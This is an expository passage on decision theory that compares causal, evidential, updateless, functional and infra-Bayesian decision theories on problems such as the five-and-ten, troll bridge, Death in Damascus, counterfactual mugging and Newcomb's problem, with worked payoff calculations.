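Other decision theories have similar devices, introduced to deal with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that knows its own program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the ten, I get nothing". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true if the agent takes the five. An agent that proved the statement would take the five, which would make the statement true.

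Löb's theorem makes this circular reasoning possible. If a logical system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied these "spurious counterfactuals" in proof-searching agents that know too much about themselves.

One remedy, which Vladimir Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe", is for the agent to take any action it can prove it will not take. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies this rule to Newcomb's problem. The agent can prove that one-boxing yields $1 million. If it could also prove that one-boxing yields $42, it could combine the two proofs to show that it doesn't one-box. The rule would then make it one-box, so its logic would have proved something false. The second proof therefore can't exist if the logic is sound. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* shows that, under a suitable consistency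 assumption, the rule is never triggered.

Modal decision theory gets the same effect without a separate rule. The agent in cousin_it's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017) lists the outcomes it can prove would follow from each action and takes the action with the best one. Abram Demski commented that this already contains a kind of chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove that the action leads to anything at all, including the best outcome, so it favours that action. Appel considers modal decision theory a special case of infra-Bayesianism, which also treats a contradiction as the best outcome. Benya Fallenstein added that the modal agent may still prove spurious statements, but only when it gets the best possible outcome anyway.

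Logical inductor decision theory uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market of traders who bet on them. If the agent always takes the five, bets on what would happen if it took the ten are void. A rich trader can therefore keep the estimated value of the ten at 0 forever without losing money. The usual fix is for the agent to take any action whose probability falls below some small ε. This forces it to take bad actions now and then, and can also mislead it. If a predictor rewards the agent for being expected to take the five but can't foresee when it will explore, the ten pays more whenever the agent explores, so the agent can wrongly conclude that the ten always pays more.

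These theories differ in how unlikely an action must be before the agent is drawn to it:

| Theory | When the agent is drawn to an unexpected action |
|---|---|
| Modal decision theory | it can prove that it won't take the action |
| Logical inductor decision theory | the action's probability is below ε |
| IBDT, contradiction worth 1 | at any probability below 1, with more pull the less likely the action is under every distribution |
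| IBDT, contradiction worth infinity | no allowed distribution makes the action certain |

Kosoy and Appel wrote in 2020 that the five-and-ten problem "falls immediately". A belief function takes the policy as an input, so the agent can look up the result of taking the ten without first supposing something it believes is false. If $10 has utility 1, taking the ten is worth 1 and taking the five is worth 0.5. However, the agent's hypotheses must still leave its own action open, because under a hypothesis in which it certainly takes the ten, taking the five would be a contradiction and would also count as 1.

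### Troll bridge

The chicken rule creates its own problem, which Demski described in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. The agent gets a utility of 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for not crossing and 0 for being blown up.

In the simplest version, the agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. The agent can reason as follows:

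1. Suppose I cross, even though I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. I would do this only if I had also proved that crossing leads to something better, so my logic is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, I can now prove that crossing leads to an explosion.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. This might be excusable in an agent that can act only on proofs, since it can't prove its own logic consistent. But the same argument also stops an agent that weighs probabilities and uses the chicken rule, if the troll punishes crossings that result from the rule. Such an agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, no matter how likely it thinks it is that its logic is sound, and it refuses to cross even if an explosion would do it almost no harm. A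 logical inductor agent that explores may cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop.

Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argued that EDT evaluates alternative actions correctly. He still called troll bridge a real and worrying problem for EDT, but one with possible ways out.

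In 2020 Kosoy and Appel concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent crosses. Because their agent's policy is deterministic, they used the same device as for the transparent boxes, a random number generator that occasionally reverses the agent's intention. The troll punishes only accidental crossings. If reversals happen 1% of the time, the values are:

intending to cross: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995

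intending to stay: 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.495

The danger now counts against staying, because only an agent that means to stay can cross by accident.

This answers the version of the problem with random exploration. It does not show what an infra-Bayesian agent would do if it also searched for proofs about itself, and Kosoy and Appel left theorem provers for later work. The agent also needs a hypothesis that does not fix whether it crosses. If it were certain that it would stay, it would cross to contradict that prediction, and a troll that punishes bad reasons could justifiably blow up the bridge.

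### Death in Damascus

Random devices play a different part in Death in Damascus. Death waits in the city he expects the agent to choose, and a random device can save the agent from him. In Kosoy and Appel's version, the agent can pay for a coin toss that chooses between Aleppo and Damascus, and Death can foresee the purchase but not the result. Let survival be worth 1, or 0.9 after paying for the coin, and let death be worth 0. The coin saves the agent half the time, so buying it has an expected value of 0.45.

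A CDT agent never buys the coin. If it thinks Death is in Aleppo with probability q, going to Damascus is worth q and going to Aleppo is worth 1 − q. One of these is always at least 0.5, which is more than the 0.45 that buying the coin is worth. But as soon as the agent settles on a city, it has reason to expect Death there, and the other city looks better.

An infra-Bayesian agent considers a copy of the problem for each prediction. Here ⊥ again marks a contradiction, worth 1.

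| Policy | Death predicted Aleppo | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted the coin | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ | 0 |
| Go to Damascus | ⊥ | 0 | ⊥ | 0 |
| Buy the coin | ⊥ | ⊥ | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The agent buys the coin, consistent with the 2020 conclusion that IBDT handles this version correctly. Its policy is still deterministic, because buying the coin is an ordinary action. If Death could also predict the coin flip, buying the coin would be worth 0, and no policy would save the agent.

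## How far the agent matches updateless decision theory

In 2020 Kosoy and Appel proved that their agent chooses as updateless decision theory (UDT) would. They used this result to derive the agent's choices in Death in Damascus and most of the other predictor problems, instead of working through each problem separately. How much this settles depends on what UDT recommends and on which worlds the proof covers.

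### One output for every input

Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The post describes an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input (all the AI's memories and sensory data) and returns an output. The world is a program that calls this algorithm at various points. An agent that doesn't know which program describes its world has a prior over several. For each possible output, it estimates how the programs would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

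The algorithm uses the input only to identify which call it is answering, not to eliminate programs or change their probabilities. It can ignore a program that never calls it on this input and doesn't otherwise depend on the answer, but only because that program adds the same amount to the value of every output.

Counterfactual mugging can be written as a program of a few lines that calls the algorithm itself on heads and Omega's prediction of the algorithm on tails. With a perfect Omega, paying is worth 0.5 and refusing is worth 0.0099, the same values as for the infra-Bayesian agent, so the UDT agent pays.

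An updateless agent ranks policies by its prior, but it still uses evidence, because a policy can respond to anything the agent sees. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white ones. Before each draw it states a probability of red, and its score rewards accuracy. After two white balls, the best answer is 5/8, which a Bayesian who updates would also give.

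The first version of UDT chose the output for each input separately, which caused a problem that Dai corrected in 2010. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it that sees the other side of the coin chooses differently. If the agent thinks the simulation will choose $20 with probability r, asking for $20 is worth 20r and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − r). When r is below 1/3, the agent asks for $10, possibly on both sides of the coin.

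The corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses all the outputs together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

chosen mapping = argmax over f of Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where f assigns an output to every input, the sum runs over the possible courses of events E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent can do this calculation before it receives any input, then look up its answer. In the coin example it always gets $20. AlephNeil argued in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) that this simple lesson about choosing strategies can stand apart from the rest of Dai's theory.

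### The Maximin UDT theorem

Kosoy and Appel's theorem concerns environments that take the agent's policy as an input. Such an environment may ignore the policy or respond to it with some chance of error, so it need not contain an accurate predictor.

Let W be a set of these environments. For each policy π, let H(π) contain the distribution over destinies that π produces in each environment in W. If W meets a continuity condition, H can be turned into a well-behaved acausal belief function, and for every utility function U

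argmax over π of [ inf over e in W of E_{π,e}(U) ] = argmax over π of [ worst-case value of π under H ]

Here E_{π,e}(U) is the expected utility of following π in environment e, and "inf" is the lowest of these expected utilities across the environments, or the value they approach from above if there is no lowest one.

If W contains a single environment, Murphy has nothing to choose, and the left side is the policy with the highest expected utility in that environment. An agent using UDT 1.1 would choose the same policy if its prior were that environment. If W contains several environments, the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across them, so Kosoy and Appel call the result "maximin UDT".

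The proof is mostly routine. The distributions in H(π) come directly from the environments in W, so their worst case is the left side of the equation. Turning H into a proper belief function adds mixtures, limit points and other elements that never lower the worst case. The conversion then shifts and rescales the values of all policies by the same amounts, which leaves their order unchanged.

The theorem therefore shows that belief functions are general enough to express the problems UDT was designed for. It doesn't show how an agent would come to have the right belief function. It also assumes that the agent knows the consequences of each policy, which Dai's algorithm relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" to work out. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* treats policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate advances on CDT and EDT. The theorem supplies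 policy selection but not an account of logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if an algorithm returned a different output.

### Problems the theorem leaves out

The agent fully matches UDT only if it may use acausal hypotheses. If its hypotheses are built from environments that respond only to actions, it can differ from UDT when pseudocausality does not hold. One example is the full-box version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega, where UDT takes one box on seeing the million.

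Kosoy later came to think that perhaps agents shouldn't be expected to succeed on such problems. A learning agent that observes something impossible under one of its hypotheses has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others. If an agent is inclined to take both boxes, the full-box hypothesis predicts that it will never see a full box. If it sees one, it drops the hypothesis, and with it the reason for taking only one box. Kosoy would give up some consistency over time to keep the ability to learn. A critic replied that a good learner should solve these problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspects that this is impossible but has not proved it.

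The continuity condition excludes other problems, such as the one in which Omega fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever. It requires that distant policy changes have little effect now. For any tolerance ε, there must be a time n such that, in every environment in W, switching between two policies that agree up to time n changes what happens now by at most ε.

Some restriction of this kind is necessary because some problems have no best policy. Suppose Omega gives the agent a utility of 1 − 1/n if it will first two-box in round n, and 0 if it never will. Waiting until round 10 yields 0.9 and waiting until round 1,000 yields 0.999, so any policy that eventually two-boxes is worse than one that waits longer. But the condition also excludes problems with an obvious best policy, such as one-boxing forever against the Omega that demands it.

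If W is finite, it is enough for each environment to be continuous by itself. If W is infinite, this may not be enough. For example, W might contain, for every k, an Omega that looks k rounds ahead. Each of these environments is continuous, but no single n works for all of them.

The definition of a policy further limits how closely the agent matches UDT. Kosoy described a game in which the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box both after pressing A and after pressing B. A UDT agent treats "I pressed A" and "I pressed B" as two inputs, assigns one-boxing to both, and gets the million. In Kosoy and Appel's 2020 definitions, a policy that presses A doesn't specify what the agent would do after pressing B, so an environment cannot depend on that choice. Kosoy offered the game as a case where an agent based on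 infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later variant of the theory, might two-box, because it may regard whoever pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable.

Finally, Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent remembers its whole history, which leaves out the absent-minded driver. A driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember, at either one, whether it has already passed the other. Let the first exit be worth 0, the second 1, and driving past both 0.25. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

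p(1 − p) + 0.25p² = p − 0.75p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 1/3. UDT recommends this plan because the driver receives the same input at both exits and so must give the same (randomised) output. A driver who reconsiders at an exit may reject the plan. Under it, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the driver may assign probability 0.6 to being at the first. Recalculating with that belief gives p = 1/3, which has an expected payoff of only 0.25 when evaluated from the start.

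An agent with perfect memory avoids this difficulty because it can continue at the first exit and leave at the second. Kosoy and Appel's policies allow this, so their theorem applies to a different, easier problem. They left the forgetful driver for later work.

### Learning without updating the prior

The agent is updateless relative to the prior it starts with, but it can still learn from what it sees if that prior is suitable. Suppose it faces counterfactual mugging every day, with a perfect Omega. It assigns probability 0.5 to the coin being fair and 0.5 to the coin always landing heads. Omega's payment on tails depends on whether the agent would have paid that day if the coin had landed heads.

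If the first k tosses all land heads, should the agent pay on the kth? A fair coin produces this run with probability 2^−k, and it is equally likely to produce k − 1 heads followed by tails, when a payer would win $10,000. The always-heads coin produces the run with certainty. Judged from the start, the policy of paying after this run gains

0.5 × 2^−k × (10,000 − 100) − 0.5 × 100

dollars. This is positive when 2^k is below 99. The agent therefore pays six times in a row and refuses from the seventh head onward. It has never conditioned its prior on the tosses, but the policy that looked best at the start tells it to stop.

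Learning of this kind requires a prior without traps. Suppose the agent also gives substantial weight to a hypothesis under which a single refusal to pay brings a utility of 0 forever. Seeing more heads gives the agent no evidence against this hypothesis, so it may keep paying to avoid a penalty that doesn't exist. An infra-Bayesian agent has the same problem, because its optimality results also apply only to learnable sets of hypotheses.

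### When the worst case and the average disagree

UDT and the infra-Bayesian agent can also make different choices when none of these difficulties arises, because UDT averages over a single prior, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent may have a set of priors. One example is a single round of counterfactual mugging with a perfect Omega and a coin whose probability of tails, q, is unknown but lies between 0.005 and 0.995. An agent that pays gets the prize with probability q and loses $100 otherwise, so paying is worth q. Refusing is worth 0.0099 however the coin lands.

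| Policy | Worst case over all values of q | Average, every value of q equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

A UDT agent with the uniform prior pays, but an infra-Bayesian agent whose only hypothesis is the whole range refuses, because at q = 0.005 a payer loses $49.50 on average.

The infra-Bayesian agent is still updateless here. It would also refuse to pay before the toss, and it refuses after heads because that was its plan. It disagrees with updateless decision theory about how to treat an unknown coin. A small change in the agent's beliefs can remove this disagreement. If the agent gives a weight of w to a second hypothesis, on which the coin is fair, paying is worth 0.5w + 0.005(1 − w), and the agent pays once w exceeds about 0.0099.

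A UDT agent could also refuse by using a prior that assigns probability 1 to q = 0.005. But that prior would serve it badly in a game that rewarded willingness to pay on tails, where the worst coin is the one that almost never lands heads. Murphy picks the bias after seeing the policy and the payoffs, whereas a prior has to be fixed in advance.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Both kinds of agent pay the $100 when the coin is known to be fair. Critics of updatelessness object to this because, after heads, the agent knows it will get nothing for its money and gives up utility for the sake of a branch that didn't happen.

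Defenders reply that we should judge a way of deciding by how well it does across all the situations it might face, weighted by the prior. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto accepts that an agent needs this if it wants only to maximise expected value by its prior. The remaining dispute is why an agent that has seen the coin should still want to maximise value by that prior.

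One answer points to cases where the same disposition seems natural. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so under CDT she should let it go. But Bob would not steal from someone he expected to retaliate. Under UDT, it is rational for Alice to be someone who retaliates if people rarely steal from such people, because she will then rarely have to carry out the threat. A defender of CDT can agree that the disposition is useful and still call the retaliation irrational, as in Newcomb's problem.

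*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes dropping the claim that paying is the better act by the standards of decision theory. Instead, the agent pays for a separate reason, something like cooperation with its past self, which makes paying look more like keeping a promise. According to the post, the recommendations stay exactly the same but become easier to accept. In Nesov's version of the problem, however, the agent never had the chance to promise anything, so it would have to honour a commitment that it would have made but did not.

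After the infra-Bayesian update, the agent still agrees with its earlier plan because its off-history utility includes what happens on tails. This does not settle whether the tails branch should still matter once the coin has landed heads. Someone who thinks it should not will see no reason to keep the off-history term, and will regard the dynamic consistency theorem as a proof about an agent with odd concerns.

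Dai has raised a related doubt. People seem to care especially about themselves, here and now, and someone with such values who sees the coin land heads cares about the version of themselves losing $100. In 2023 Dai wrote that UDT avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the agent has no such values, and was no longer sure that the theory was on the right track. Kosoy answered that such a person would still do better to commit in advance to caring about their copies. On this view, failing to do so is irrational, much like making plans for tomorrow that one predictably abandons.

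### Which prior, and how soon

An agent that follows its prior forever keeps its prior's mistakes. Soto argues that in complex environments updateless agents would probably do worse on average, because they stay stuck with poor early beliefs and coordinate badly with one another. The agent in the daily mugging could correct itself because its prior included the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. If it had been certain that the coin was fair, it would have paid every day.

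Waiting to learn more before choosing a policy also has a disadvantage. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit has the same reason to commit to paying as with the coin. If it works out the digit before choosing a policy, it will refuse to pay whenever the answer is the one for which Omega asks for payment. But mathematical knowledge is useful for other things, so the agent has to decide what to learn before it knows how useful the information will be.

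Committing before learning more becomes dangerous when several agents are deciding at once. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.3 for swerving while the other goes straight, and 0 for a crash. A driver that sees what the other does before choosing can always get at least 0.3. A driver that is 90% sure the other will swerve expects 0.9 from committing to go straight before it learns anything more. If both drivers reason like this, they crash.

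*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) describes such situations as commitment races. An agent known to be updateless has an advantage in them, which creates pressure to become updateless as soon as possible. According to the post, an early general AI might hastily adopt a version of updatelessness that copes badly with possibilities it hadn't thought of. An open-minded updateless agent would instead remain open to revising its commitments when it discovers such possibilities.

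The maximin rule, which plans for the worst case, makes reckless commitments less attractive in the race but does not remove the problem. An infra-Bayesian driver with total uncertainty about whether the other driver has already committed values going straight at 0 and waiting at 0.3, so it waits. It avoids the crash, but a rival that knows this can commit and get the payoff of 1. If, under the infra-Bayesian driver's hypothesis, the other driver will respond to its policy by swerving, it commits.

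Kosoy has sketched a way for infra-Bayesian learners to bargain in repeated games. Each learner starts by aiming for the best payoff it considers possible and gradually lowers its demands until some group of players can secure what its members want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, two similar learners reach an outcome where neither can do better without the other doing worse. If one lowers its demands much faster than the other, both may end up defecting. Kosoy had not written out the full proof when describing the idea, and Dai still considered most of UDT's open problems far from solved.

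### Why not Bayesianism plus UDT?

A Bayesian UDT agent is the special case of an infra-Bayesian agent in which every hypothesis contains a single environment. One reader of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism asked what the theory adds, apart from elegance, if UDT can already handle predictors by choosing policies instead of actions under an ordinary prior. The usual answer is that single-environment hypotheses are not enough when the true world is missing from the prior.

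Counterfactual mugging can show the difference. A Bayesian UDT agent faces it every day, assumes that the tosses are independent with some unknown probability of tails, and initially considers every value of that probability equally likely. After n tosses with t tails, it estimates the probability of tails on the next toss as (t + 1)/(n + 2), and its best policy is to pay on heads whenever this estimate is above 1/101.

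In fact, someone who can predict the agent controls the coin and makes it land heads exactly on the days when the agent would pay. The agent pays on the first 99 days. Its estimate has fallen to 1/101, so it refuses (assuming it refuses when the two options tie), and the coin lands tails. This raises the estimate, and the agent pays for another 100 days before it refuses again. The cycle repeats forever. The agent loses about $99 a day, though by its own estimates each payment is a slightly favourable bet. Choosing whole policies doesn't help, because the agent ranks them by a prior in which every hypothesis is false.

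An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that allows the coin to behave in any way. This hypothesis is true, and it guarantees 0.0099 a day to an agent that refuses. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable, its average utility will eventually be at least about that high, whatever other hypotheses it has.

A Bayesian could fix this case by adding the hypothesis "the coin lands heads whenever I would pay". UDT permits environments that depend on the policy, so the agent would soon learn the trick. But this works only for tricks that someone has thought to include, and Kosoy argued on AXRP that an agent cannot list every world that contains an exact predictor of the agent.

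How much the sets help in practice is less certain. A hypothesis that allows everything guarantees the agent no more than it could get by never paying. To win the prize from an honest Omega with a fair coin, the agent also needs a hypothesis specific enough to guarantee that paying is worthwhile. Another commentator expects that an infra-Bayesian agent would need infeasibly detailed hypotheses to perform well. In that case, neither a Bayesian nor an infra-Bayesian agent could follow its theory in full.

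## Comparison with functional decision theory

To compare policies, a UDT agent has to work out what would happen if its algorithm returned each possible answer. Functional decision theory (FDT) focuses on that step. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended it in a philosophy journal.

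### Choosing the output of a function

An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that other things in the world may also compute. It chooses the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output.

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but if the sum had a different answer, both displays would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because one could have been green without changing the other.

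In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because its choice cannot affect the twin's. An FDT agent reasons that the twin computes the same function and will reach the same answer, so it compares $1 million with $1,000 and cooperates.

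An EDT agent also cooperates, but it treats every correlation this way. Suppose a lesion makes people want to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard account, an EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, since the lesion does not depend on its decision function's output. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and some philosophers had thought this combination inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a CDT agent treats the two cases differently if it can bind itself in advance. It would commit to one-boxing before Omega's prediction, but it would see no benefit in committing not to smoke.

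The formal rules differ in which variable the agent sets and in how it uses its observations. Let P be the agent's probabilities, x its observations, and G a graph of which variables depend on which. The "do" operator sets one variable in G and changes only the variables downstream of it.

CDT: argmax over a of E[ U | do(action = a), x ]

FDT: argmax over a of E[ U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]

The slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

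An FDT agent uses the observation x only to determine which output to vary, such as its response to a full box or to an empty one, and does not condition on x. In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb, suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time and that the agent two-boxes when the box is empty. With $1,001,000 as utility 1, one-boxing on a full box has expected utility 0.989 and two-boxing on it has 0.011. The agent therefore takes one box even when it sees the million, as a UDT agent would. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, though they think this matters only in problems with several agents.

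### Supposing something impossible

A function always returns the same output for the same input. If FDT's output in Newcomb's problem is one-boxing, the statement "FDT outputs two-boxing" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". The agent still has to make a claim about what would happen if the statement were true, and such a claim is called a logical counterfactual.

Ordinary logic gives no usable answer about what would happen if FDT recommended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. FDT recommends one-boxing, so the supposition is contradictory, and everything follows from a contradiction. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, discusses this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions, but they accept whatever follows because they are usually looking for a contradiction. By that standard, if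 FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

Supposing a false result creates a similar problem for probabilities. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything they imply, so if it keeps the axioms but supposes a false result, its probabilities are no longer coherent. Schwarz also asks whether FDT's answers in other problems would stay the same if it gave a different answer in one. If they would change, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

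Yudkowsky and Soares found that it doesn't help to ask instead what would happen if the agent used a different function. The predictor models the function the agent really uses, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor expecting that function to behave like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition. Schwarz wonders why the agent could not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A here", which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false.

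Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by requiring the graph G as an input. They call learning such a graph from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They think the obstacle is technical, though, since people reason comfortably about mathematical claims that may turn out to be impossible. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, because a predictor may use only an approximate model of the agent. They acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had a full theory of either.

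Logical counterfactuals still have no generally accepted definition. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to mathematical claims, but as the five-and-ten problem shows, its estimates for an action the agent never takes can stay wrong forever. In practice, authors judge the dependence case by case. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a lesion that affects the smoker's decision rule instead of the desire to smoke. It concludes that FDT should still recommend smoking, because the decisions of other people who share your decision function are irrelevant to you.

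### What a belief function does instead

The 2025 version of infra-Bayesianism came with the claim that IBDT approximates FDT, with the advantage that a learning agent can run IBDT as code.

IBDT uses a belief function instead of logical counterfactuals. This function maps policies to outcomes, so the agent can look up the result of two-boxing, just as it can look up the result of taking the ten in the five-and-ten problem. This is close to Schwarz's suggestion that the agent should suppose it is a certain kind of agent.

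Both theories can be run as code on Newcomb's problem, so that alone does not distinguish them. A short program can carry out FDT if it is given a graph of the problem. The program that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem was given the predictor's response to every policy. In both cases, a person had already worked out how the prediction depends on the agent.

IBDT's main advantage is that an agent may be able to learn this dependence. Suppose the lesion causes headaches instead of a fatal cancer, so that the agent can face the choice many times. If it tries both policies, it finds that its headaches are equally common whether it smokes or not. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, it finds the box full when it one-boxes and empty when it two-boxes. The agent therefore learns to smoke and to one-box, as an FDT agent would, without a theory of which correlations are logical.

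This advantage is still largely theoretical. The learning theorems require a learnable set of hypotheses, and efficient algorithms exist only for narrow classes of problems.

On a first encounter, the agent has no evidence about which hypothesis is right, so its choice depends on its prior. The twin prisoner's dilemma is an example, with utility scaled so that $1,001,000 is worth 1. If the hypothesis makes the twin's action match the agent's policy, cooperating is worth 0.999 and defecting 0.001, so the agent cooperates. If the hypothesis treats the twin as a stranger who may do anything, Murphy makes the twin defect. Cooperating is then worth 0 and defecting 0.001, so the agent defects.

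An FDT agent can predict that its twin will match its action in an unfamiliar game if it knows that the twin runs the same program and its graph includes this link. An infra-Bayesian agent's belief function records that the twin's action matches the agent's policy, but not why. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has no reason to expect another match in an unfamiliar game unless its prior connects the two games.

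With these payoffs, the agent cooperates even if it gives the matching hypothesis little weight. If that hypothesis has weight w and the stranger hypothesis has weight 1 − w, cooperating is worth 0.999w and defecting is worth 0.001, so the agent cooperates once w exceeds about 0.001. The threshold is higher when the payoffs are less lopsided. If mutual cooperation is worth 0.6, mutual defection 0.4, defecting alone 1 and cooperating alone 0, w has to exceed 2/3.

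### Where the theories agree

The table shows whether each theory leads to the policy with the highest expected utility before any observation. Defenders of CDT reject this standard, as they do in Newcomb's problem. The FDT and UDT agents have a correct model of the problem. The IBDT agent has a hypothesis that contains one copy of the environment for each possible prediction and assigns utility 1 if the agent's action contradicts the prediction.

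| Problem | Best policy | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT | IBDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | one-box | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | pay | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | one-box only if empty | no | undefined | yes | yes | yes |
| Full-box version, Omega errs 1% of the time | one-box if full | no | no | yes | yes | tie in one episode, yes from two episodes on |
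| Full-box version, perfect Omega | one-box if full | no | undefined | yes | yes | tie however often it plays, yes with an acausal hypothesis |

Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss counterfactual mugging, but an agent following their rule would pay, because changing its response to heads also changes Omega's prediction on tails.

EDT is undefined in the two rows where an observation can have probability zero. Schwarz objects that many authors define conditional probability in ways that avoid this. An EDT agent that used such a definition would take both boxes whatever it saw, so both entries would become "no".

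IBDT also agrees with FDT on two problems that its developers did not choose. In the mechanical blackmail problem from *Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost the agent $1 million. The blackmailer starts the program only if they predict that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, but an FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts it.

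Let losing nothing have utility 1 and losing $1 million have utility 0. In the copy where the blackmailer predicted payment, paying has utility 0.999, while refusing contradicts the prediction and is assigned utility 1. In the copy where the blackmailer predicted refusal, no threat arrives and both policies have utility 1. Refusing has the better worst case, so the IBDT agent refuses as well. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing has expected utility 0.9991 under either theory, still more than the 0.999 from paying. Both agents start paying once the error rate exceeds 0.1%.

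The other problem, Death on Olympus, comes from *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Death goes wherever he predicts the agent will be. Dying in Aleppo or Damascus is worth 0, and escaping him there is worth 1,000. Dying on Mount Olympus is worth 500, because the agent gets to talk to the gods, but surviving there is worth −1. Both cities have a higher payoff than Olympus wherever Death is waiting, so a CDT agent never climbs. An FDT agent climbs because Death will meet it anywhere, so it compares only the payoffs for dying: 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. An IBDT agent also climbs, because every wrong prediction is a contradiction for it, which leaves the same comparison.

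IBDT can therefore fairly be said to approximate FDT's choices when wrong predictions that would harm the agent are likely enough to be exposed. Its reasons for those choices are different, and with a perfect Omega in the full-box version, the choices can differ too.

### Objections to the verdicts

Most of the complaints about FDT's choices also apply to IBDT, because the two theories choose so similarly. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and calls it insane not to pay. Refusers may attract less blackmail, but this person has already received the threat. One commenter replied that the situation is impossible, because a perfect predictor would never have blackmailed an FDT agent. Schwarz answered that the blackmailer is very reliable but not perfect, so an FDT agent can still be blackmailed. An IBDT agent with the hypothesis above would also refuse,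 even after the threat arrives, because it keeps to its plan.

*A critique of functional decision theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a harsher case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if taken, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in Left because it predicted that the agent would take Right. It would have put no bomb there if it had predicted Left. The predictor made its prediction by simulating the agent, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. MacAskill argues that FDT tells the agent to take Left and burn. This violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent certain of every option's outcome should take the best option.

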